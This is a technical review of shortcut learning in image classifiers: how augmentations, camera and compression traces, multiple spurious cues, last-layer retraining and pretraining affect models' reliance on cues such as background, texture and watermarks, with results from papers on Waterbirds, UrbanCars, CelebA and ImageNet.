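| 20% | 86% | 94% | 90% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 90% |
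| 100% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

Colour therefore keeps helping the network predict the training labels until every image is grey. On new colour images in which colour is unrelated to the label, the combined rule would be right only half the time. The grey copies still help the network learn shape, because it cannot use colour to predict their labels and so they keep producing large gradients. A developer could then make the network use shape by turning new images grey as well.

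Random recolouring is more effective than greying. If the program gives 20% of the images one of the two classes' colours at random, colour again predicts the label 86% of the time, but the network cannot distinguish the recoloured images from the rest. If colour and shape make their errors independently, the most accurate rule is to follow shape whenever the two indicate different labels. Colour still carries some information, so a network can lower its cross-entropy loss by using colour to become more confident, unless the program recolours every image.

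### Random crops and the use of texture

The standard random crop keeps between 8% and 100% of an image's area. It makes position less useful as a cue, but it can also make texture more useful, because a crop often cuts off part of a dog's outline but rarely removes all of its fur. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* with cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin.

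In one experiment, four networks trained on ImageNet with random crops had a lower shape bias than the same networks trained with crops from the centre of each image: it fell from 37.5% to 28.2% for AlexNet, from 15.8% to 11.2% for VGG-16, from 28.4% to 19.5% for ResNet-50 and from 27.9% to 23.1% for Inception-ResNet v2. However, random crops also raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%.

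Colour distortion, blur and noise had the opposite effect. The team trained a ResNet-50 with these augmentations, adding them one after another and applying each to a random half of the images. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
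| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + altering 75% of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias is a disputed measure. Sobel filtering, which reduces an image to its edges, raised it to 24.8%, mainly by making texture answers rarer. The share of shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.8% with this filtering. With the full set of changes in the table, shape answers more than tripled.

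A higher shape bias did not always make the network more robust. Colour distortion alone brought most of the improvement on sketches, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The last three steps raised the shape bias by another 26 points, but they improved accuracy on sketches by less than one point and lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly five. These results come from older training methods. Many current recipes already include strong colour changes, so adding more may help less.

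### Traces of cameras and compression

Colour changes and blur also alter the faint traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in the pixels. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) found that these traces affect which images a model treats as similar. *Invisible Shortcuts* attributes this sensitivity to people photographing and processing different subjects in different ways. In a large collection of web images, for example, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, because photographers stand far from the players.

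The team first measured how strongly JPEG settings are associated with class labels in two versions of ImageNet. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are small and could partly reflect chance, since V tends to rise with the number of classes. Models trained on ImageNet-21k were still more sensitive to the traces than models of the same four designs trained on ImageNet-1k. But the datasets also differ in size, and the models were trained with different recipes, so this comparison alone cannot show that the association caused the difference in sensitivity.

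A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one to each ImageNet class and recompressed the training images. They varied the share of images that received their class's setting, while the rest received a random one. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version and measured its sensitivity in two ways:

- **Prediction:** they trained a simple classifier to read the JPEG setting from the network's features.
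- **Distraction:** they classified each test image by its most similar reference images. In one condition, the reference images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and in the other, those of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy shows how much compression interferes with recognition.

Both measures rose with the strength of the correlation. When JPEG settings were random, the classifier could barely predict them. With strong correlations, the network became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images with the same link between class and compression, as expected of a shortcut. It also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the experiment varied only compression. Vision transformers behaved similarly.

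The researchers also trained CLIP-type models on three sets of 6.4 million web images, in which the association between caption topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. The strongest association consistently led to the most distraction and the poorest recognition. This sensitivity therefore arises with captions as well as class labels. A network trained on AI-generated images from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings, was about as sensitive as one trained on real photographs, perhaps because the generator reproduces traces from its own training data.

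To make a ResNet-50 less sensitive to the camera and to image processing, the team added colour jitter (random colour changes), greyscale and blur to the standard set of augmentations already used in its training. Blur alone reduced the network's sensitivity to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Using all three together reduced both.

The other remedy adds one linear layer after the output of an already trained model, whose weights stay fixed. A small classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the new layer's output. Then the layer learns to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible, to move apart the features of images with the same setting, and to keep its output close to the original features. The two steps alternate ten times. This requires images with known settings, which the team made by recompressing ImageNet. The table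 compares the remedies, and its last three rows give the distraction in percentage points.

| | Neither | Three augmentations | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Predicting compression (chance: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Distraction by compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
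| Distraction by type of camera | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Each remedy lowered accuracy by about one point, and together they lowered it by 1.7 points. The linear layer learned only from changes in compression but also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. Even with both remedies, the classifier could predict compression better than chance, so the features still contained the traces, though they interfered less with recognition.

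The three augmentations also improved accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions. The gain was smaller on ImageNet-C, from 44.2% to 45.0%. That test applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to ImageNet photographs (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*). Greater resistance to camera traces is only one possible reason for these gains. The earlier results on sketches suggest that greyscale training also prepares a network for drawings without colour.

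Removing the traces has another drawback. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, networks that were more sensitive to the traces were better at telling AI-generated images from photographs.

### Classes that augmentation harms

An augmentation can preserve the label for one class but not for another. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with increasingly aggressive random crops. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

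Their explanation is that the crops erase what defines some classes. When they showed cropped images to finished models, some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognise once half of it was missing. They also proved that if an augmentation makes some labels false and the network fits all its training data, the network must end up with a systematic error, because it has learned the false labels. (On a medical image, the crop may remove the disease itself.)

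Random crops hurt only a minority of classes. At the 99% confidence level, they failed to improve accuracy for 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, 0.7% with a vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. But the harm can carry over to other tasks. A frozen ResNet-50 pretrained with random crops had 30% accuracy on one class of a wildlife dataset, compared with 70% when pretrained without them.

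Part of the apparent harm from augmentation comes from ImageNet's labels. Many photographs show several objects but have only one label, and some classes are nearly identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with corrected labels that allow several right answers. The average accuracy loss for the 50 most affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. For the barn spider, the strongest crops now gave the best result. No class lost more than 11 points, though 37 classes still lost more than 4.

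Kirichenko and colleagues then looked at which classes the networks confused. Among the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% between things that often appear together. Another 16% involved ambiguous labels, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Augmentation by cropping can create a shortcut when two things appear together in a photograph. A photograph labelled "academic gown" often includes a mortarboard, the flat cap that graduates wear. If a crop keeps only the cap, the network trains on a picture of a mortarboard with the label "academic gown". Similarly, a crop of a car can look like a picture from the class "wheel", so the network learns to label wheels as cars.

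This also explains why the classes that suffered did not recover when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them. In the example, the false labels come from crops of cars, so leaving the wheel pictures whole does not help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the 50 classes that networks had begun to wrongly predict more often. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes |
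|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder for the classes predicted too often | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Their method recovered nearly half of what mild cropping would have gained for the affected classes, with almost no loss in average accuracy.

Other augmentations also affect classes unevenly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that colour changes often increased confusion between classes that differ mainly in colour, and *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines uneven effects in methods that mix images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method that, in tests on five datasets, limited how much augmentation widened the accuracy gap between classes. Kirichenko and colleagues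 recommend that developers check for such harm by also training a model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' errors class by class.

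## What happens when an image offers several shortcuts

Most augmentations disturb some cues and leave others intact. Blocking one cue can also make a model less accurate on images where another cue is misleading. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the paper that introduced UrbanCars, is named after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

### Two ways that blocking a cue can backfire

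In UrbanCars, the background and a second object each match the car's body type in 95% of the training images. Both cues usually support the right answer, so the network has large margins and learns little from most images. Suppose an augmentation makes the second object useless as a cue, and the margin on an image falls from 5 to 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin then grows in size from about 0.007 to 0.12, roughly 18 times. Training strengthens features that restore the margin, and the easiest one left is the background, so the network may rely on the background more than before.

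Accuracy can also fall while reliance on the background stays the same. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a linear model that adds up the evidence from independent features. A feature that is right with probability p adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the total if it points to the correct label and subtracts the same amount if it does not. This amount is 2.9 for a cue that is right 95% of the time and 2.2 for a shape feature that is right 90% of the time. The model is correct when the total is above zero. The table shows the results for cars whose shape points to the correct label.

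| Misleading cues in the image | No cue blocked | Object blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Object | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background and object | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

When only the background misleads, the model is right at first because the object cancels out the background's effect. Blocking the object removes this accidental correction, so the model gets these images wrong even though its weight on the background has not changed. Alavi proves that, in this model, blocking another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups.

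Blocking one shortcut also made a model more easily misled by the other in real photographs. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second cue and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the result. Blocking the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and blocking the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with neither cue blocked, 93.4% with the background blocked, 85.8% with the watermark blocked and 98.2% with both blocked.

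A drop in accuracy on images where every shortcut cue misleads suggests that the network relies more on the remaining cue or less on the intended feature. The drop cannot come from losing a helpful cue, because none of the cues were helping on those images.

### The watermark in ImageNet

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found that many ImageNet training images in the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. The carton images in the validation set have no watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation images.

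To test for this shortcut, the team made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a semi-transparent watermark of Chinese characters over every image. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The watermark also raised CLIP models' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, possibly because web images of cartons often have watermarks.

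The drop in overall accuracy is close to a worst case, because the team chose the characters partly for having the largest effect of the seven texts it tried. Another Chinese text lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 points, so some of the errors may simply come from text covering the object.

The team also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at cues other than the watermark. Style transfer made the network less dependent on texture, and replacing the background made it less dependent on the background. With either one, the accuracy gained on cartons by adding the watermark rose from 30 to 36 points. The augmentations could plausibly have caused this, since style transfer keeps the outlines of the characters and a new background leaves the characters on the carton in place. But ImageNet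 has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three photographs.

Pretraining on more data had mixed effects in the team's ImageNet tests. SWAG is a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With only a new last layer trained on ImageNet, it lost 20 points on art and cartoons, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone lost 50. However, it lost 10.4 points on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only model. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the background drop to 4.4 points, so the effect of pretraining also depends on how developers adapt the model.

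### Which methods traded one cue for another

UrbanCars allows a cleaner comparison because the test set contains every combination of cues equally often. The table shows how many points accuracy fell below in-distribution accuracy when the background, the object or both were misleading. A negative number means accuracy was higher.

| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
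|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Noise around the car, grey over the car | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice, after one epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
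| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

On UrbanCars, CutMix nearly tripled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background, while more than halving the drop caused by a misleading object. Accuracy also fell from about 28% to 10% when both were misleading, so the larger background drop cannot be due only to the network losing help from the object. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label between them by area. The background covers at least two-thirds of an UrbanCars image, so many patches show little else, and the network learns to predict the label from the background. On Waterbirds, CutMix lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%.

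Balancing the training images by one cue gave a different pattern. When they were balanced by object, accuracy fell from about 82% to 33% on cars where only the background was misleading, but rose slightly, from 29% to 31%, where both cues were misleading. Once the network stopped using the object, it did about equally badly on both groups. This is what we would expect if the object had been helping the network classify cars with misleading backgrounds and that help was lost, although the paper describes it as amplified reliance on the background. Balancing by both cues avoided the problem but left only about 80 training images, which explains the low overall accuracy.

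Just Train Twice does not need cue labels. It trains a network briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the first network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The cue the method suppresses therefore depends on how long the first network trains.

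Some reported trade-offs are too small to mean much. *Sebra* (2025) reproduces these UrbanCars results and gives a standard deviation of 5.1 points for the object loss under ordinary training. The rise from 11.2 to 13.3 with Just Train Twice is less than half of that.

### How Last Layer Ensemble works

Last Layer Ensemble, the remedy proposed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, gives each known cue its own augmentation and its own last layer:

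1. The developer lists the cues and writes an augmentation that changes each one. For UrbanCars, one augmentation swaps the background and another swaps the object.
2. All images pass through one shared network that extracts features.
3. Separate last layers learn to classify the original images and each kind of altered image. UrbanCars needs three such layers.
4. Another small classifier learns to recognise which alteration an image has. Its gradients do not reach the shared network, which might otherwise learn the cues from this task.
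5. For a new image, the program weights each last layer's class scores by the probability of the matching alteration and adds them up.

The method does not require knowing which cue each training image contains, but the developer must know the number and types of cues. On UrbanCars, the team also used masks of the cars and objects, and used cue labels on the validation set to decide when to stop training. According to the paper, the method may amplify cues the developer has not identified.

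The largest remaining loss on UrbanCars was 5.9 points when the shared network was trained and 43.3 points when it was frozen, so most of the gain came from learning better features. On ImageNet, where the team froze the network, the loss from the watermark fell from 25.4 to 6.2 points. A single last layer trained on all the augmentations reduced it almost as much, to 6.7 points, but did worse on texture.

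### Later work on multiple cues

A single model is sometimes enough, without an ensemble. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and trained one ResNet-50 with the background and object randomised in every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1%, while in-distribution accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%. The images had to be stored in layers so that the program could swap each part exactly. With AI-generated edits, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0%. Across the datasets Alavi checked, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

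Methods that need fewer labels have improved, but their results vary. *Sebra*, which uses no cue labels, reports losses of 6.5 points for the background, 7.8 for the object and 17.3 for both. In Alavi's rerun, Sebra's object loss was 14.8 points, more than the 10.1 for ordinary training, but with a standard deviation of 8.0 across three runs. ShortcutProbe, which uses class labels on held-out images but no cue labels, kept all three losses near 3 points.

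Results on faces are less encouraging. *BiasEdit* (2026) tests models on CelebA, with smiling correlated with both gender and age. Ordinary training reached 46.9% worst-group accuracy, and the best of three earlier methods reached only 51.8%. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) reports worst-group gains of up to 8%, but its method needs a label for every cue during training.

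Developers may also overlook cues that affect only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, mapped the image regions associated with a known shortcut attribute and grouped similar maps. Within single datasets, they found several distinct patterns with different error rates, which one average map would hide.

### When blocking one cue weakens others too

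In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a layer trained to remove only JPEG compression traces also made models less sensitive to resizing and camera type. The paper presents this as contradicting the Whac-A-Mole finding and suggests that models use a broad class of faint traces instead of a separate cue for each setting.

Another experiment in the paper supports this idea. In an ordinary ResNet-50, information about JPEG settings weakens in the deeper layers. In a network trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their classes, this information keeps getting stronger, and so does information about resizing, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

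One interpretation is that the outcome depends on whether the cues share a signal. Compression and resizing both change fine detail, so suppressing the features that carry one may suppress the other. A street background and a fire hydrant have little in common, so a network can stop relying on one and still rely on the other. Alavi added eight independent, artificial cues to photographs of cats and dogs. Blocking four of them did not protect against the other four, and accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on images where only the unblocked cues were misleading.

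None of these experiments varies how much signal the cues share, so this remains an interpretation. The studies also measure different things. The UrbanCars tests measure accuracy when cues contradict the label, and a model can then lose support it had by accident. The compression tests measure how much each trace, on its own, interferes with recognition.

### What this means for combining the four defences

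Combining defences helps only if they address all the cues that matter. Alavi's baseline on UrbanCars was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with random crops and flips, yet its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. None of these measures removes the correlation between a car and its background or the object beside it.

More data of the same kind helps less as the number of cues grows. If each cue misleads in 5% of images, independently of the others, a set of 8,000 images contains about 400 in which a given cue misleads, 20 in which two given cues both mislead, and one in which three do. Developers therefore need to collect or create images in which several cues mislead at once.

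These methods may not have to block every shortcut cue. In Alavi's linear model, the intended feature only has to outweigh the remaining cues combined. A shape feature that is right 90% of the time outweighs one cue that is right 80% of the time, but not two such cues. It therefore makes sense to block the strongest cues first, but a weak cue that seems harmless alone can matter when combined with others.

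Faulty augmentation also does more harm when a shortcut remains in the images. In Alavi's bird experiment with only the background blocked, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the training images showed a bird of the wrong class. In those images, the watermark still matched the label but the bird did not. A crop that removes the labelled object could do similar harm, so developers should check both the altered images and the model's accuracy on each combination of cues.

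## What transfer learning improves and what it carries over

Most of the networks in the Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars experiments started from pretrained weights, and many still learned shortcuts. Pretraining can help, though, because it provides features that a network could hardly learn from a small target dataset alone. It can also introduce cues that the target dataset does not contain.

The two common ways to adapt a pretrained network both replace its last layer, because the source classes rarely match the target classes. Fixed-feature transfer trains only the new layer, while full fine-tuning also updates the pretrained weights. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 feature values per image, so for a two-class task it needs only about 2,000 weights, compared with more than 20 million in the rest of the network. Fixed-feature transfer therefore works with few images, but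 it can only reweight features the network already has, whereas full fine-tuning can change them.

### What pretraining contributes

A network can represent the intended feature well and still misclassify images because its last layer relies too heavily on a spurious cue. To test the representation separately, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, replaced each network's last layer with one trained on held-out images in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. If worst-group accuracy is then high, the earlier layers must encode enough information about the intended feature.

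In this test, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with features that had not been trained on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the features on Waterbirds before the test raised this to 92.9%. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds but came much closer to the pretrained networks' accuracy on CelebA, probably in part because CelebA has about 34 times as many training images.

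ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% on Waterbirds with frozen features and 94.3% after fine-tuning. That version includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so the network had already learned most of the task. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. On CelebA, where the source classes overlap less with the task, the best results were 88.3% with frozen features and 92.2% with fine-tuning.

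Without the balanced retraining, the benefit of pretraining varied widely. A version of ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with its ordinary last layer. On CelebA, none of the 78 trained models exceeded 51%, although balanced retraining of the last layer reached 92.2% with the best features. Most of the failure on CelebA therefore came from the last layer.

### Retraining only the last layer

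The retraining method comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's 2022 paper, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had the matching background. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

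| Birds on the matching background in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could tell the birds apart when the background was removed. It had learned the intended feature, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

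To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues passed held-out images through the frozen network, kept equal numbers from each group, and fitted a new last layer to the resulting features. They repeated the fit ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. A penalty on the size of the weights helped remove irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, because the cue helps on images like those in the training set.

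The method needs cue labels for the held-out images, and it can only use features the network has already learned. The Waterbirds networks may have learned theirs largely from ImageNet, so the team also trained a small network from random weights. Each image had a handwritten digit in the top half as the shortcut cue and a harder picture in the bottom half that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, training a new last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy achievable from the bottom half. When the digit always agreed, this still worked well if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. A network may never properly learn a difficult feature if the cue alone predicts every training label.

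Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on a model's reliance on texture. Doing so on photographs repainted by style transfer raised the shape bias of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0%, while Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training the whole network on such images.

### Why the held-out images have to be balanced

Later studies reported gains from retraining the last layer even on unbalanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested why. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the first round of training and for the retraining, while keeping the number of images constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when its images were better balanced than those in the first round, and it did harm when they were less balanced.

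Hill and colleagues also found that the earlier successes involved hidden balancing. One method gave more weight to images that the network got wrong, which are often the counterexamples. Another used the Waterbirds validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Like collecting more data, retraining the last layer therefore requires a larger share of counterexamples, but a developer needs them only in a small held-out set.

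More recent tests confirm that the choice of last layer matters, although the size of the gain varies. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, a November 2026 paper, fitted last layers to frozen features from four networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Ordinary last layers had worst-group accuracies between 20% and 84%, while methods designed for robustness averaged between 63% and 95%. These ranges may be somewhat too high, because the main analysis leaves out 33 of 200 runs whose worst-group accuracy was too low.

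Part of the problem is that a last layer tends to rely on features that vary a lot. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive this from the bias toward small weights that Puli and colleagues also used in their explanation. A feature that varies five times as much as another needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the output. Because the penalty depends on the square of the weight, it is only 1/25 as large.

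Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling and recombining the features until they are uncorrelated and all vary equally. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without using cue labels. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on a text dataset. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the features that vary most are the shortcut cues. If the intended feature varies most, whitening removes a useful preference for it.

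Retraining the last layer can also fall short because of the features it relies on. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows in theory that ordinary training learns the intended features well only if they predict the label with much less noise than the shortcut cues do. In tests that included medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that a retrained network can improve on its worst group and still be susceptible to the shortcut cue. *$A^2$* (2026) proposes acting on the input instead, before the cue can enter the features.

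### Unfamiliar images and biased data

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) reports that pretraining helped with images unlike any in the target dataset, but not with biases in that dataset. In one experiment, ImageNet photographs had a colour tint that predicted the class in training but not in the test. In another, only the test photographs were tinted. Pretrained vision transformers fine-tuned on each version showed close to zero effective robustness to the misleading tint and substantial effective robustness to the unfamiliar one.

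Models pretrained by other developers followed a similar pattern. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet, the best of 55 pretrained models gained only 1.8 points of effective robustness, though some of the 55 gained much more on sketches.

This seems to conflict with ConvNeXt's 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the training data are heavily biased, but the two results use different measures. Worst-group accuracy includes gains that come with higher ordinary accuracy, which effective robustness excludes. A pretrained network may also learn more from a few counterexamples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, because it can already recognise the birds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this effect as consistent with their rule, since the network is extending what it learned from a few images to many unfamiliar ones.

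### How a bias survives in a linear model

A pretrained network can also bring a shortcut cue with it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. It multiplies each value in an image x by a weight, adds up the products to get the score w · x, and turns the score into a probability σ(w · x), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). If the label y is 1 or 0, one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss is:

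w_new = w − η (σ(w · x) − y) x

The learning rate η and the expression in brackets are single numbers, so each step changes the weights by a multiple of x. After any number of steps, the total change is a sum of multiples of the target images. The set of all such sums is the span of the images, and training cannot change the weights in any direction at right angles to it.

Suppose that an image has only two values, one for the animal's shape and one for a yellow square. In the source dataset, the square went with the positive class, so the source weights are (1, 1). No target image contains a square, so the second value is always 0. For the image (2, 0) with label 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the step is:

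w_new = (1, 1) − 0.5 × (0.88 − 1) × (2, 0) = (1.12, 1)

The second weight stays at 1 because the training program multiplies its update by 0 every time. If training ends with weights (2, 1), a negative image (−1, 0) has a score of −2, which is correct. The same image with a bright square, (−1, 3), has a score of 1, which is wrong. A test set without squares would not reveal the problem.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, would eventually make the second weight small, but this can take a very long time. With the settings from one of Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, it would shrink the weight of a linear model by less than 0.1% over the whole run.

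Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a more general version for target data on which the loss has a minimum. The final weights are the sum of a part determined by the target data alone, (2, 0) in the example, and the part of the starting weights at right angles to the target images, (0, 1). Pretraining therefore affects only how the model treats features absent from the target images, so it can make a model robust to an unfamiliar tint but also leave it sensitive to a yellow square.

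If some target images of both classes contain squares, the second value is no longer always 0, and gradient descent can lower the second weight, provided that weight is trainable. If a frozen layer instead outputs only the sum of shape and square, f = x₁ + x₂, a new last layer can only multiply f by some weight a. The score is then a·x₁ + a·x₂, so the square counts as much as the shape regardless of which target images are used.

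If the frozen layer also outputs the square separately, as g = x₂, the last layer can learn f − g, which is the shape alone. Balanced data can therefore correct a frozen network only if its features let the last layer separate the cue from the intended feature. The features in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues apparently allowed this well enough.

Deep networks are not linear, so the argument does not apply to them exactly. When full fine-tuning changes the early layers to fit the target images, it may also change how those layers respond to a cue that none of the images contain.

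### From a yellow square to tennis balls

Salman and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer, mostly with ResNet-18. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels, pretrained a network on the altered dataset, and adapted it to several other datasets that had no squares. They then added squares to test images that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how many it got wrong. For comparison, they did the same with a network pretrained on the original ImageNet, since a square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture.

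With fixed features, the network pretrained on squares made more of these errors on every target dataset. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it. A small share of marked source images was enough to cause the effect, and adding more did not consistently strengthen it after transfer.

The team then added squares to target images at random, so the squares were unrelated to the labels. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning but only reduced it with frozen features. The linear example suggests this would happen if the frozen features mix the square with other information.

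The next two experiments used naturally occurring cues. In one, the team chose source photographs of cats and dogs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so that people appeared with dogs but not with cats. The target set had 485 photographs of each animal and no people. The adapted networks were still highly sensitive to people, both with fixed features and after full fine-tuning.

For CelebA, the task was to tell old faces from young ones. The biased source set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, while a balanced comparison set had 2,500 of each. The team adapted networks trained on each source set to three target sets of 10,000 faces, which were 100%, 80% and 50% women. In all three, each gender was split evenly between old and young, so gender did not predict age. Yet after both kinds of transfer, and with all three target sets, the networks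 from the biased source remained more sensitive to gender than those from the balanced source.

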